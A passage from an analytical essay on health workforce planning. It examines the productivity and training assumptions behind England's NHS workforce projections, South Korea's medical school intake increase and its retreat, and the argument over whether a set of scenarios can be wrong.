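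Before the pandemic, productivity grew by a long-run average of 0.7% a year, on a broader measure that covers buildings and equipment as well as staff, and it had begun to fall even before 2020. Ten years of growth at 0.8% reduce the staff required for a given amount of care by about 8%. Without that gain, a workforce of 2.3 million would need roughly 190,000 more people, which is over half of the projected shortage even at its upper limit. The modellers tested other rates, but only from 0.6% to 0.93%, which changes the staff required by about 75,000. Their highest and lowest assumptions about how many staff would leave differed by a similar number, 73,000.

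The number of medical school places is the hardest part of the plan to defend. NHS England had estimated that the country could in theory admit between 9,360 and 15,000 medical students a year by 2030. It chose the top of that range without assessing whether universities and hospitals could teach so many. The modellers also assumed that England would have stopped recruiting doctors from abroad by the mid-2030s. The National Audit Office considers this unreasonable and warns that, if the assumption is wrong, the country will train too many doctors. A student who starts in 2028–29 will become a GP in 2038–39 at the earliest and a consultant in the 2040s, but the model stops in 2036–37. It therefore ends before the largest increase in places produces any fully qualified doctors. The National Audit Office recommends extending the model further ahead.

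The plan had some flexibility. The government funded only the first stage, which raises medical school places from 7,500 to 10,000 by 2028–29, and NHS England promised to refresh the projection about every two years. The plan also proposed four-year medical degrees and a large expansion of newer roles, such as an increase in nursing associates, who support registered nurses, from 4,600 to over 64,000. The evidence for substituting some staff for others is weak in places. For example, trainees make up 93% of the additional doctors in general practice, and the modellers had to assume how much of a qualified GP's work each trainee replaces, and used 19%.

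The review did not happen as planned. Rolewicz's *Plan B* (2025), an analysis for the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, describes the plan's growth targets as overambitious. The government's 10 Year Health Plan rejected that growth in staff less than two years after the workforce plan was published. In September 2025, ministers opened a call for evidence on a replacement, the *10 Year Workforce Plan* (2025), which is still unpublished more than three years after the original.

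The new approach relies even more on productivity. According to the Health Foundation, the government expects a better mix of skills in teams and staff time freed by technology to make up for having fewer staff than planned. It also wants 92% of patients to wait less than 18 weeks for non-urgent treatment by 2029, so the smaller workforce would have to provide faster care. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, quotes the government criticising "the fiction that we can recruit endlessly more staff". The government's evidence is an estimate by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, that every working-age adult would be working in health and social care by 2100. This is a fair objection to extending the trend indefinitely, since the 2023 plan would have increased staff by 2.6% to 2.9% a year, which doubles the workforce in about 25 years. But the estimate for 2100 doesn't help a planner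 decide how many doctors England needs in 2035.

The King's Fund, a health think tank, calls planning for fewer staff a valid political choice, provided the government bases it on realistic evidence about productivity. The government should publish the rate of productivity growth it assumes and what would happen at half that rate. If it cuts training places because it expects gains from technology and those gains don't arrive, the country will be short of doctors for at least ten years unless it recruits abroad, which the 2025 plan restricts by capping new overseas recruits at 10% by 2035.

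Doctors can also lack work while planners forecast a shortage. Pulse quotes Tom Dolphin, council chair of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, saying that 1,000 new places in the 2025 plan would not be nearly enough to end unemployment and underemployment. Extra medical students become consultants only if the later stages of training expand too.

### South Korea: a large increase and a retreat

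South Korea made a bigger change in one step. In February 2024 the government announced that medical schools would admit 5,058 students a year from 2025 instead of 3,058. It cited three research estimates that the country would be about 10,000 doctors short in 2035, and added 5,000 to that shortage for areas that already had too few doctors. Medical school takes six years, so five of the larger classes would graduate by 2035, adding 10,000 doctors.

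Most trainee doctors walked out in protest, and the government returned the intake to 3,058 for 2026. A new official committee then estimated a shortage of roughly 1,500 to 4,900 doctors in 2035 and 5,700 to 11,100 in 2040. In February 2026 the government chose a smaller, staged increase, starting with 490 additional places in 2027. The committee's upper estimate for 2040 is close to the original figure for 2035, so part of the dispute was about when the shortage would arrive. A staged increase suits uncertainty about timing better than adding 2,000 places at once.

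Changes in productivity or working hours could greatly alter the size of South Korea's doctor shortage. The country has well over 100,000 doctors. If their productivity rose by 0.8% a year, as the English modellers assumed for the NHS, the number required would fall by about 8% in ten years, enough to remove most of a shortage of 10,000. If doctors worked 8% fewer hours instead, the shortage would almost double.

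### Can a set of scenarios be wrong?

Critics can fairly object that scenario planning protects bad modelling, because a planner who publishes scenarios showing a shortage, a balance and a surplus can always point afterwards to the one that came true. The Australian scenarios for 2025 were so far apart that almost any outcome would have fallen between them. A wide range may also hide careless work. The National Audit Office found that NHS England's modellers had combined different scenarios to produce their published ranges without documenting why they chose those combinations.

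Defenders reply that scenarios are for comparing decisions and don't need to predict anything. The National Audit Office similarly argues that workforce modelling is very unlikely to produce a single "correct" answer and is a tool for discussing which policies are desirable and feasible. The worked example supports this view, since the planner found a sensible first intake, 600, without knowing which demand path would occur.

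A forecast's scenarios can also all be wrong. The United States trained more anaesthesiologists than any of Abt's scenarios called for and still ran short. Planners usually discover such failures too late, and a modeller can avoid being proved wrong at all by making the range of scenarios wide enough.

The defence is therefore convincing only if each scenario includes something others can check early. In the worked example, the high path requires 7% more GPs than the low one by year five. NHS England's assumptions for 2021–22 to 2024–25 imply a total rise in staff productivity of about 4.6%, which analysts can already check against the data. Modellers should also separate forecasts from targets. The National Audit Office found both among NHS England's assumptions. Some continued past trends, while others depended on new policies and large investments. A missed target doesn't show that the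 modeller misunderstood the workforce, but patients face a shortage either way, so the planner needs a scenario in which the government misses the target.
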